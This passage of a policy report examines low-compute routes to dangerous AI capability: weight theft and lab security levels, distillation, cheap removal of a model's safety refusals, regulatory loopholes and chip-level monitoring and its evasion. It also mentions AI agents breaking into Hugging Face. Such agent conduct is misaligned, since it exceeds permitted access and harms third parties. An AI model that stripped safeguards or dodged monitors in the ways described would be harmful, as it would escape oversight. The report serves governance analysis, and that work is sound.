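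Better training methods would also raise the ceiling on ability. If developers could still pretrain at today's scale, and the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, a run of that size in two years would match a run today that used about eight times as much compute. To hold ability steady, regulators would have to keep lowering the compute limit.

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 to spend more time on safeguards, and that OpenAI paused some internal training. If open-weight models keep improving at their usual pace during these delays, they probably depend less on the frontier than the American accusations of distillation suggest. The results will take months to appear, because a pretraining delay affects only later releases, and the new chip restrictions will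 make them harder to interpret. A two-month pause by the leaders alone could also cut a four-month lead over open-weight models by up to half, leaving defenders less time to prepare for each new open-weight release.

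## What changes when weights are stolen rather than published?

A developer chooses which weights to publish and when, but a thief can take any model the developer has, including those it offers to only a few customers or keeps to itself. The low-compute routes would then start from the strongest models instead of published ones, which trail them by roughly four to seven months in hacking ability.

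### What a thief would get

Anthropic offers one of its most capable models in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest safety report, notes that they have identical weights. Fable 5 is on general sale and has broader coverage by classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Mythos 5 has less coverage and is available only by invitation. The classifiers aren't part of the weights, so someone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5's, without any classifiers.

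The stolen model would still have the refusals from its safety training. Removing those from GLM-5.3 cost a few thousand dollars. Removing them from a larger model would probably cost more, but hardly enough to deter someone able to steal it.

The developer would also no longer be able to see how people used the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported their accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on.

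Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the unreleased Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and hasn't been through the full set of pre-release tests. A thief could therefore obtain a model before its developer had finished testing what it can do.

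Theft would make distillation easier. Someone with the weights can read the reasoning that closed developers hide and can record the probability of every possible next token instead of only the text.

One advantage of publication over theft is that defenders also get the model. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models mistook its work for an attack. A stolen model might stay with a single government or gang, which would limit how many people could misuse it but give everyone else no warning. If the thief posted the weights online, the result would be the same as publication, except that the developer might have judged the model too dangerous to publish.

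### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of weight security starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry. The report sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the protection needed to stop each class.

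| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and untargeted attacks | not specified |
| SL2 | professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | not specified |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and insiders | two |
| SL4 | the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 a year | four |
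| SL5 | the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | eight |

RAND's researchers listed 38 ways an attacker might get closer to the weights and had experts judge how feasible each was for each class of attacker. They then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could use the technique it guards against. Eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for any attacker less capable than a state, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them. RAND also warns that strong protection in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Careful network security is of little use if there is a second, less secure copy of the weights.

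The lower levels are mostly good ordinary practice, such as keeping weights on servers rather than laptops and logging who uses them. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software designed to make copying them difficult. SL5 would keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except while the model is serving users. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

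The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of employees at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The framework is therefore a good guide to what a company needs against criminals but a much rougher guide to what it needs against states.

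### How well do laboratories protect their weights?

Anthropic raised its security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The controls mainly target sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. This level of protection is closest to RAND's SL3, although Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. In the full report on these measures, the company said it expected its first version to be imperfect.

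Anthropic's 2026 *Frontier Safety Roadmap* states that the company must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in several areas, including preventing the theft of its models.

Outsiders' estimates are similar. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. He acknowledged that no laboratory states its level publicly. At a 2026 congressional hearing, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said that the United States couldn't protect its weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them (House Select Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*). His institute campaigns on competition with China, but his view is consistent with what RAND's experts and Anthropic have said about state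 attackers.

According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August report, Anthropic confirmed in April 2026 that a few contractors at outside firms had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic closed the gap the day it learned of it, but it learned from an outside tip, after the access had been open for several weeks.

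The incident is weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights, which are separate from the accounts people use to send requests, but better evidence of how quickly it notices intruders. Anthropic had also found that its classifiers had been off for eleven months on the systems its contractors used, and concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

Other developers may be better or worse protected. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that security teams at AI companies are trying to improve protection without slowing development, and that the SL5 Task Force is turning RAND's highest security level into a standard that companies could adopt.

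### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

No developer has publicly confirmed that an outside attacker broke into its systems and took the weights of a frontier model. RAND counted one known leak, and arguably a second, of a model among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had already given its model to outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access, so neither leak was a break-in at the developer.

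In autumn 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to access their weights illegally. Alper writes in a Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) had published similar letters to nine companies in April, asking whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models.

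The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. RAND reports that state-backed intruders usually go undetected for years. National security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of never became public. A company also has commercial reasons to keep a theft quiet. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, would classify the unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident".

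### What a thief saves and still has to pay for

A thief avoids the whole cost of training, along with the failed experiments, the data collection and the engineers' salaries. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and less than $0.005 per thousand tokens for running such a model. At that price, the cost of running GPT-4 would match the cost of training it after

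$78 million ÷ $0.005 × 1,000 = 15.6 trillion tokens

Ten thousand agents, each writing 37 tokens a second, would take about 16 months to produce that many. (This ignores the cost of reading their input.)

The thief would still need chips to run the model. Closed developers don't publish the size of their models, but one copy of a model ten times larger than GLM-5.3, stored at one byte per weight, would need at least seven eight-chip H200 servers, which together would rent for about $150 an hour. Running a thousand copies would take at least 56,000 chips. A thief with limited access to chips could therefore use the model only on a small scale, so chip controls would still have some effect.

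Ord argues that stolen weights are worth less when inference takes more compute. In his scenario, training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-5 while developers use 100 times as much compute on each task.

share of cost avoided by theft = training cost ÷ (training cost + inference cost)

Suppose a model cost $200 million to train, and one thief needs $10,000 of inference at today's level while another needs $100 million.

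| What the thief wants | Share avoided at today's inference cost | Share avoided at 100 times that cost |
|---|---|---|
| A few difficult results ($10,000) | over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| A large operation ($100 million) | 67% | 2% |

Ord's point holds for the large operation, where theft saves only 2% of the cost once inference becomes 100 times as expensive. For a thief who needs only a few results, the higher inference cost makes almost no difference, as Ord acknowledges. The most expensive hacking attempt in the UK AI Security Institute's tests cost $60, so a hundred attempts at that price would cost $6,000. At 100 times the price they would cost $600,000, which a state or a successful criminal group could afford.

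The argument is also less persuasive when the thief is a state. The table shows the saving as a share of the cost, but the thief avoids spending the same $200 million in every case. A state may also want the model because it can't build or buy one that good at any price. Stealing from a well-protected laboratory takes resources that mostly states have, and states are also the attackers best able to pay for inference. Small groups have the most to gain from cheap, targeted use, but they would probably have to wait for somebody else to leak the weights.

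### Tying weights to approved hardware

Frontier models take up terabytes, and developers can use this against a thief. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights, so that an unusually large transfer stands out and security systems can block it. The time needed to copy a model out is

time = file size ÷ permitted rate

Copying a 7.5-terabyte file takes about two hours at one gigabyte per second and 87 days at one megabyte per second. A model's answers to its users need far less bandwidth. The 64 chips that Ayoub and colleagues tested produced 6,281 tokens a second, or about 25 kilobytes of text, so a limit of one megabyte per second would still allow forty times that output.

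Anthropic called its 2025 limits preliminary and expected to tighten them over time. RAND's experts disagreed about the idea. Some called it incredibly useful, while others said it wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Such limits are probably difficult partly because developers regularly have to move whole models between data centres, and each exception for these transfers weakens the limit.

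Developers can easily encrypt stored weights, but a chip normally needs them decrypted to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a protected part of the chip, where other programs and even the machine's owner can't read them. To get the decryption key, the chip uses a secret key built into it to sign a statement identifying itself and the software it is running. The developer's system checks the statement and sends the decryption key only if it has approved both the chip and the software. A thief who copied the encrypted file couldn't run it on other hardware.

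RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. It would be especially useful when a developer's model runs in someone else's data centre. But it depends on the chip and the approved software having no serious flaws. It also doesn't stop people who gain access to the running model without taking its weights, as the contractors did with Mythos Preview, or prevent distillation, which needs only the model's outputs.

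Neither protection helps once weights are published. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a public model has no value. A developer could in principle distribute encrypted weights that run only on approved chips, which would make the model's refusals harder to remove. But users couldn't inspect or retrain such a model, and those are two of the main reasons people want open weights.

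## Do current laws and export controls reach these routes?

Most AI laws and export controls apply to the low-compute routes only when someone uses a lot of compute. Further training counts towards the legal thresholds in Europe and California, but small amounts rarely trigger a duty, and the thresholds exclude compute used to run a finished model. An American rule from November 2026 on renting chips abroad reaches furthest, because it covers running models as well as training them.

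### Four ways to stay below a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos's *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines how a developer could build a very capable model without reaching a training-compute threshold. The developer could fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse parts of existing models, or add parameters to a trained model and continue training it. It could also use far more inference than is normally economical.

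Whether the three training methods avoid a law's compute threshold depends on which training runs count toward it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, expands it, and trains it with another 6 × 10^24. Counting all the training behind the final weights gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but counting only the latest run gives 6 × 10^24, which is below it.

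Heavy inference evades both laws because it adds no training compute. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. This example and a similar one from Ord are plausible mainly for tasks such as hacking, where answers are easy to check.

Even a well-drafted definition depends on developers counting their compute honestly. Regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari found that none had an independent technical way to check them.

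### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, this total includes work that improves the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning probably counts.

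This makes it harder for a developer to avoid the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But the threshold is high enough that a model with GLM-5's pretraining would need another 3.2 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach it, or about 100 million reinforcement learning attempts of 100,000 tokens each.

The Recital's mention of synthetic data could bring in distillation, if the teacher's compute counts when another company supplies it. Counting it would make little difference, because running a teacher ten times GLM-5's size to produce 160 billion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1.3% of the threshold. The teacher got its ability from its own pretraining, which the Recital doesn't list among the compute a student's developer must count.

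A separate rule applies to companies that change someone else's model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat such a company as the model's provider, the Act's term for the party legally responsible for it, if the company's training used more than a third as much compute as the original. For GLM-5, a third is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.2 million H100 GPU-hours.

Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 500 times less. The rule depends on how much compute a company used, not on what the training changed, so someone could remove all of a model's refusals and publish the result without becoming its provider.

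If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. This power suits a model like GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability more than doubled on some tests without new pretraining. But the Commission first has to learn what the model can do, and by then thousands of people may have downloaded it.

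### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. A company therefore can't avoid the law by training its own model in stages.

The law does less to regulate people who modify other companies' models. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. If a company downloads a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and trains it further with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the resulting model is above the threshold, but the company appears to have none of the law's duties because it supplied less than 5% of the compute. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above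 $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments modelled on California's law, which doesn't mention distillation. Even with the distillation clause, the law would miss small cases, since training a model of GLM-5's size on 160 billion tokens of another model's answers costs about $43,000. The clause could have mattered for a large company if the $5 million threshold counted the cost of pretraining the student model.

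### Nothing is due for running a model longer

In September 2026, Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary arrangements, and found that none of them imposes a duty on inference. The comparison leaves out US state laws, but California's threshold also counts only training compute. Using a hundred times the normal compute on every answer therefore creates no extra duty under any of these regimes.

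The EU AI Act partly closes this gap. It counts inference that generates training data before a model's release toward its compute threshold, and developers of models above the threshold must keep monitoring for serious incidents while the models are in use. The threshold doesn't cover heavy use of a model that stayed below it, such as when an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it for a thousand attempts.

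Adding a threshold for inference would be difficult because inference arrives as many small requests from many customers, often sent by software, whereas a training run is one large job. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests also intrudes on privacy much more than monitoring a training run. Even the most technically detailed defence of the EU's threshold, by Erben and colleagues, covers only training and leaves enforcement on inference as an open problem.

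### The American rule on weights

The United States briefly planned to control exports of model weights themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, and companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS began withdrawing the rule on 13 May and told its officials not to enforce it.

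The formal withdrawal took another eighteen months. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the weights control among the parts BIS removed in November 2026, along with a related provision on weights produced abroad.

The withdrawal made little difference to the low-compute routes. The rule left out open-weight models, so it wouldn't have affected Zhipu's publication of GLM-5.3 or anyone's download of it. Thieves would have ignored the licensing requirement, but the rule could have made theft harder by giving the government a say over which foreign data centres held copies of the strongest closed models.

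### Renting chips abroad

In October 2023, BIS extended its controls on selling advanced chips to China to cover chips sent to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but didn't make clear whether that included renting out the chips' computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this left Chinese companies unable to lawfully buy the best chips but apparently free to rent them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers.

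BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and in force since 19 November, restricts such renting. (It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules used "AI", because of a recent executive order.) Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A data centre needs a licence if it later starts providing such computing with chips it already has. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign.

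The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, which for these chips is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The figure agrees with Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A company that stays just within the limit can still do a lot, assuming 50% utilisation as before:

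| Job | H100 GPU-hours | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Removing GLM-5.3's refusals, as Anthropic did | 2,200 | 3 hours |
| Training on 160 billion tokens of another model's answers | 22,000 | 29 hours |
| Ten million reinforcement learning attempts | 180,000 | 10 days |
| 1,000 chips for the two months between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 1.4 million | 11 weeks |
| Pretraining GLM-5 | 3.6–3.8 million | 6.5–7 months |

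The limit therefore mainly slows pretraining and the largest reinforcement learning runs. It is far too high to affect anyone removing a model's refusals or training it on copied answers.

The rule has more effect on large-scale use. BIS states that it concerns computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and the limit counts chips regardless of their use. At the rates Ayoub and colleagues measured, 760 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, could run about 1,500 fast agents. An operation with 10,000 agents would need 5,000 H200s, more than six times the limit. Jones Day, in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), interprets the rule as also covering remote access used to train or supply models for the restricted companies, which would stop them from paying an outside firm to do the training.

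The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Inference and much of reinforcement learning don't need such connections, so it is harder to apply the limit to them. The rule also covers only companies from the listed countries, so a criminal group in Europe could rent the same chips without anyone needing a licence.

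Its legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand its authority, apparently because it thought it needed the expansion. Congress hadn't passed the bill by 12 November, when three committee chairmen asked for it to be included in the annual defence legislation, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. BIS now claims that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, which a company challenging the rule in court would surely cite.

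The rule is interim, and public comments are open until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have until 17 February, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the effect on Chinese developers will depend partly on how many it approves.

Rules on direct sales, by contrast, have loosened. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips, including the H200, to China, and began considering applications individually (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions include safeguards against remote access. Eight H200s are enough to run GLM-5.3.

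### What the government has done about distillation

The White House memorandum of April 2026 and the September advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI put pressure on Chinese developers and may lead to penalties, but neither makes distillation illegal. American developers' own remedies are to close accounts, improve detection and enforce their terms of service.

Commentators have called for tougher measures, including the sanctions that Just Security advocates. The government could also put the companies on the Entity List, so that suppliers would need a licence to export American goods, software or technology to them. In the November rule, BIS threatens to list people who help evade the chip controls, but it doesn't mention distillation as a reason for listing.

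Putting a company on the Entity List would be a weak remedy for distillation, because distillers collect text through ordinary customer accounts. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025. It released GLM-5 a year later, and in the summer of 2026 Anthropic still attributed millions of exchanges with Claude to it. Listing does make chips harder to get, so it could limit what a company does with the copied text. Financial sanctions would go further by cutting a company off from American banks and customers, but they would risk Chinese retaliation.

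### An example: adding 5 × 10^22 FLOP to an open model

Suppose a firm downloads GLM-5 and trains it further with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. This takes 28,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which would cost about $56,000 at $2 an hour. Thirteen chips could do it in 90 days.

| Rule | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic-risk presumption | all training behind the model, against 10^25 FLOP | about 6.6–6.9 × 10^24, below the threshold |
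| EU, modifying another company's model | the firm's own training, against a third of the original's | about 2% of the limit, so the firm isn't a provider |
| California, and New York from 2027 | training compute, against 10^26 FLOP | far below the threshold |
| US export rule on renting chips | chips rented abroad, if the firm is Chinese | 13 chips, against a limit of about 760 |
| US export rule on weights | withdrawn | no duty |

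The firm has no duties under any of these rules, but only because Zhipu published how many tokens it used. If the firm had no way to estimate GLM-5's training compute, the Commission's fixed limit of a third of 10^23 FLOP would apply. The firm used 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above that limit, so it would become a provider and would have to document its changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it had used. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore create duties for firms that modify its model.

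The firm would also become a provider if the original model took less than 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, but such a model would have to be very small. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

These calculations would be the same whether the firm used its 28,000 GPU-hours to teach the model customer service or to teach it to build attacks. Ordinary criminal law would apply once somebody used the model to break into a computer.

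## Could controls built into chips reach small training runs and inference?

Current laws do not cover small training runs or most inference, partly because regulators cannot see them. Several proposals would build controls into chips. These controls could cover small jobs only if nearly every capable chip had them, including chips already sold. Most of these controls would also show a regulator that a chip was busy, but not what its user was doing.

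### How the proposals work

A location check tests whether a chip is still where its exporter sent it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and servers in other places narrow the area further. Ansari's survey of twenty hardware controls cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

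Metering counts the operations a chip performs. H100s already keep such a count, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging and didn't design them to resist tampering. One proposed design would put about 10,000 small security circuits on each chip. At up to 40,000 transistors apiece, they would take up at most half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design would seal a second processor in with the chip to monitor everything that goes in and out, but nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. To compare a run with a legal threshold, a regulator would also have to add up the counts from every chip involved without counting any work twice.

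Expiring licences use the chip's meter to limit how much it can be used. The chip uses up an allowance as it works, and its owner needs a new signed licence to continue. In a version proposed by RAND, a chip's performance drops to 1% of normal when its licence runs out.

Limits on fast links between chips would make it hard to combine them into large clusters. Pretraining a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging data. One proposal would let chips exchange data at full speed only within an approved group, and at less than 1 GB per second with chips outside it. No chip has such a limit today, and researchers are getting better at pretraining over slow connections.

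Workload classification uses a chip's physical behaviour to work out whether it is training a model or running one. Training requires extra computation to update the weights, which gives it a different pattern of power and memory use. A monitoring program can learn to recognise this pattern without access to the model or its data.

### Can a monitor tell training from inference?

In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against users who try to hide what they are doing, but two studies have since done so.

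In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their detector separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the detector to catch them. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once.

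The weakest result was for light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When the person hiding the job had studied an earlier version of the detector, the new version caught only 43% of these runs. This is a serious weakness in controlling low-compute routes, because light fine-tuning can change an existing model with little compute.

The detector also depends on accurate readings. A customer who rents a chip normally can't alter what the cloud company reads from it, but an owner who controls all the software can report false figures. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such an owner would require tamper-resistant counters, a secure channel for the readings and protected monitoring software. No chip offers all of these in a form that regulators could rely on.

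Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of an H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Disguised light fine-tuning was again the hardest to catch, with 48% to 88% detected, until they added a rule based on the brief drop in power when the weights change, which raised detection to at least 98%. However, the study used only one chip and models of up to 21 billion parameters. An inspector would also need physical access to every chip, and probably a continuous presence on site.

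Even a good detector would raise many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training work as training when tested on runs it hadn't learned from. If a regulator checked 10,000 servers, ten of which were secretly training a model, the detector would probably flag all ten, along with about 300 that weren't. Repeated checks would help only if the detector didn't mislabel the same jobs every time.

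### What each control could do about the low-compute routes

| Control | Frontier pretraining | Fine-tuning or refusal removal on one server | Inference | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | show whether chips have left an approved place | the same | the same | near-term, using software |
| Metering | measures the size of the run | records some extra use | records volume | needs research |
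| Expiring licences | can stop it | can stop it, if the issuer knows about it | can stop it, if the issuer knows about it | needs research |
| Limits on fast links | slow it down | no effect | no effect on a single server | speculative |
| Workload classification | detects it | usually detects it, but is weakest on light fine-tuning | recognises it as inference | in use with cooperative customers, near-term against evasive ones |

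Distillation involves two of these jobs. The teacher model's owner sees ordinary inference, and the student's developer runs a modest amount of training.

A meter is well suited to enforcing a training-compute threshold, because the threshold is a total, but it provides little information about a small job. The 2,200 GPU-hours that Anthropic used to remove a GLM-5.3 model's refusals are about 3% of what an eight-chip server can supply in a year. An allowance low enough to prevent that job would also prevent nearly all other uses of the server.

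Licences are the only control in the table that could stop any kind of job. They would work best against smuggled chips, which would become almost useless for training and inference once the issuer refused to renew their licences. But an issuer has no reason to refuse a law-abiding company whose employee misuses a server for a week, unless it learns of the misuse some other way. Remote switch-off would also give the few countries that control chip production power over everyone else's data centres. Ansari considers this political objection harder to overcome than the engineering problems.

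None of these controls distinguishes a model writing customer emails from one writing attack code, but the company running the model can do so by checking requests and answers. In a separate paper on inference, Ansari judges that 15 of 20 possible controls could already be built with working commercial technology. However, none of them is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings also cover only commercial services, not people running downloaded weights at home.

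### How many chips would a regulator have to cover?

The number of chips a job needs depends on how long its owner is willing to wait. The table allows 90 days, as before, and assumes 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling. The last column uses an illustrative world stock of ten million H100s, and its values would rise in proportion if the stock were larger.

| Job | H100 GPU-hours | Chips needed | Power | Most clusters of this size in the stock |
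|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at 10^26 FLOP | 56 million | 26,000 | 32 MW | 385 |
| Pretraining GLM-5 | 3.6–3.8 million | 1,700–1,800 | about 2 MW | about 5,700 |
| Ten million reinforcement learning attempts | 180,000 | 83 | 0.1 MW | 120,000 |
| Removing GLM-5.3's refusals | 2,200 | 8 | 0.01 MW | 1.25 million |

One chip would be fast enough for the last job, but the model needs about eight to fit in memory.

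If monitoring misses 1% of the stock, or 100,000 chips, someone who wants to pretrain a model at 10^26 FLOP would have to gather a quarter of those chips in one place and find 32 megawatts to power them. Small jobs don't require gathering the chips. The same 100,000 chips make up 12,500 eight-chip servers, and each server could be used to remove a model's refusals. Monitoring can therefore have many gaps and still detect frontier pretraining, but it would need almost complete coverage to detect small jobs.

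Hardware controls would take years to spread even if governments required them now. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, then another four years before enough chips have it. Meanwhile, older chips would still work. Eight A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, could supply the computation to remove GLM-5.3's refusals in five to six weeks, if the model fit in their memory.

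Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability. If progress continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated, the roughly 1,750 chips needed to pretrain a model like GLM-5 in 90 days would fall to 16 in about four and a half years. By the time the new hardware was common, even pretraining at GLM-5's level might take only a small cluster, though memory requirements would probably keep the number of chips above 16.

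Tampering is also a bigger problem for small jobs. Ansari argues that even a state couldn't economically open and alter thousands of chips one by one, so hardware controls need only make tampering expensive and leave evidence of it. That argument is good when applied to frontier pretraining, but much weaker when applied to someone who needs eight chips.

### What governments could do sooner

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for checks that the US export-control agency, BIS, could introduce within about a year. They rate timed location checks as highly effective and not invasive, although nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls and they reveal little about chips in transit or storage. They also rate on-site inspections highly, but these are expensive and inspectors can be deceived. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege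 that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro passed off non-working replicas as equipment they had already smuggled to China.

Eight of Avellar and Grunewald's ten methods concern where chips are or who has them, and the other two concern how chips are used. Exporters could compare a buyer's stated purpose with its line of business (rated low in effectiveness), and auditors could check how much computing a cloud company supplies to each customer (rated medium). Neither method would show what a particular computing job was for.

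Another approach is to keep most AI chips in a few large data centres, so that fewer places need monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes doing this by restricting small buyers' direct purchases and offering them cloud access instead. This would help more with small jobs than most on-chip controls would, because the cloud company could check its customers' identities and monitor their workloads. Universities and small firms would lose the option of running sensitive work on their own machines. The restrictions would not affect existing chip owners, and a customer refused in one country could try a provider in another.

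### A limit of sixteen chips

The strictest detailed proposal is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a ban Ruiloba Portilla analysed. It would also require any connected group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect few individuals.

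The proposal is stricter on further training of an existing model than on pretraining. The times below are based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that the chips use fast 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

| Size of run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10^22 FLOP | no approval needed | up to a week | removing GLM-5.3's refusals (3.9 × 10^21) |
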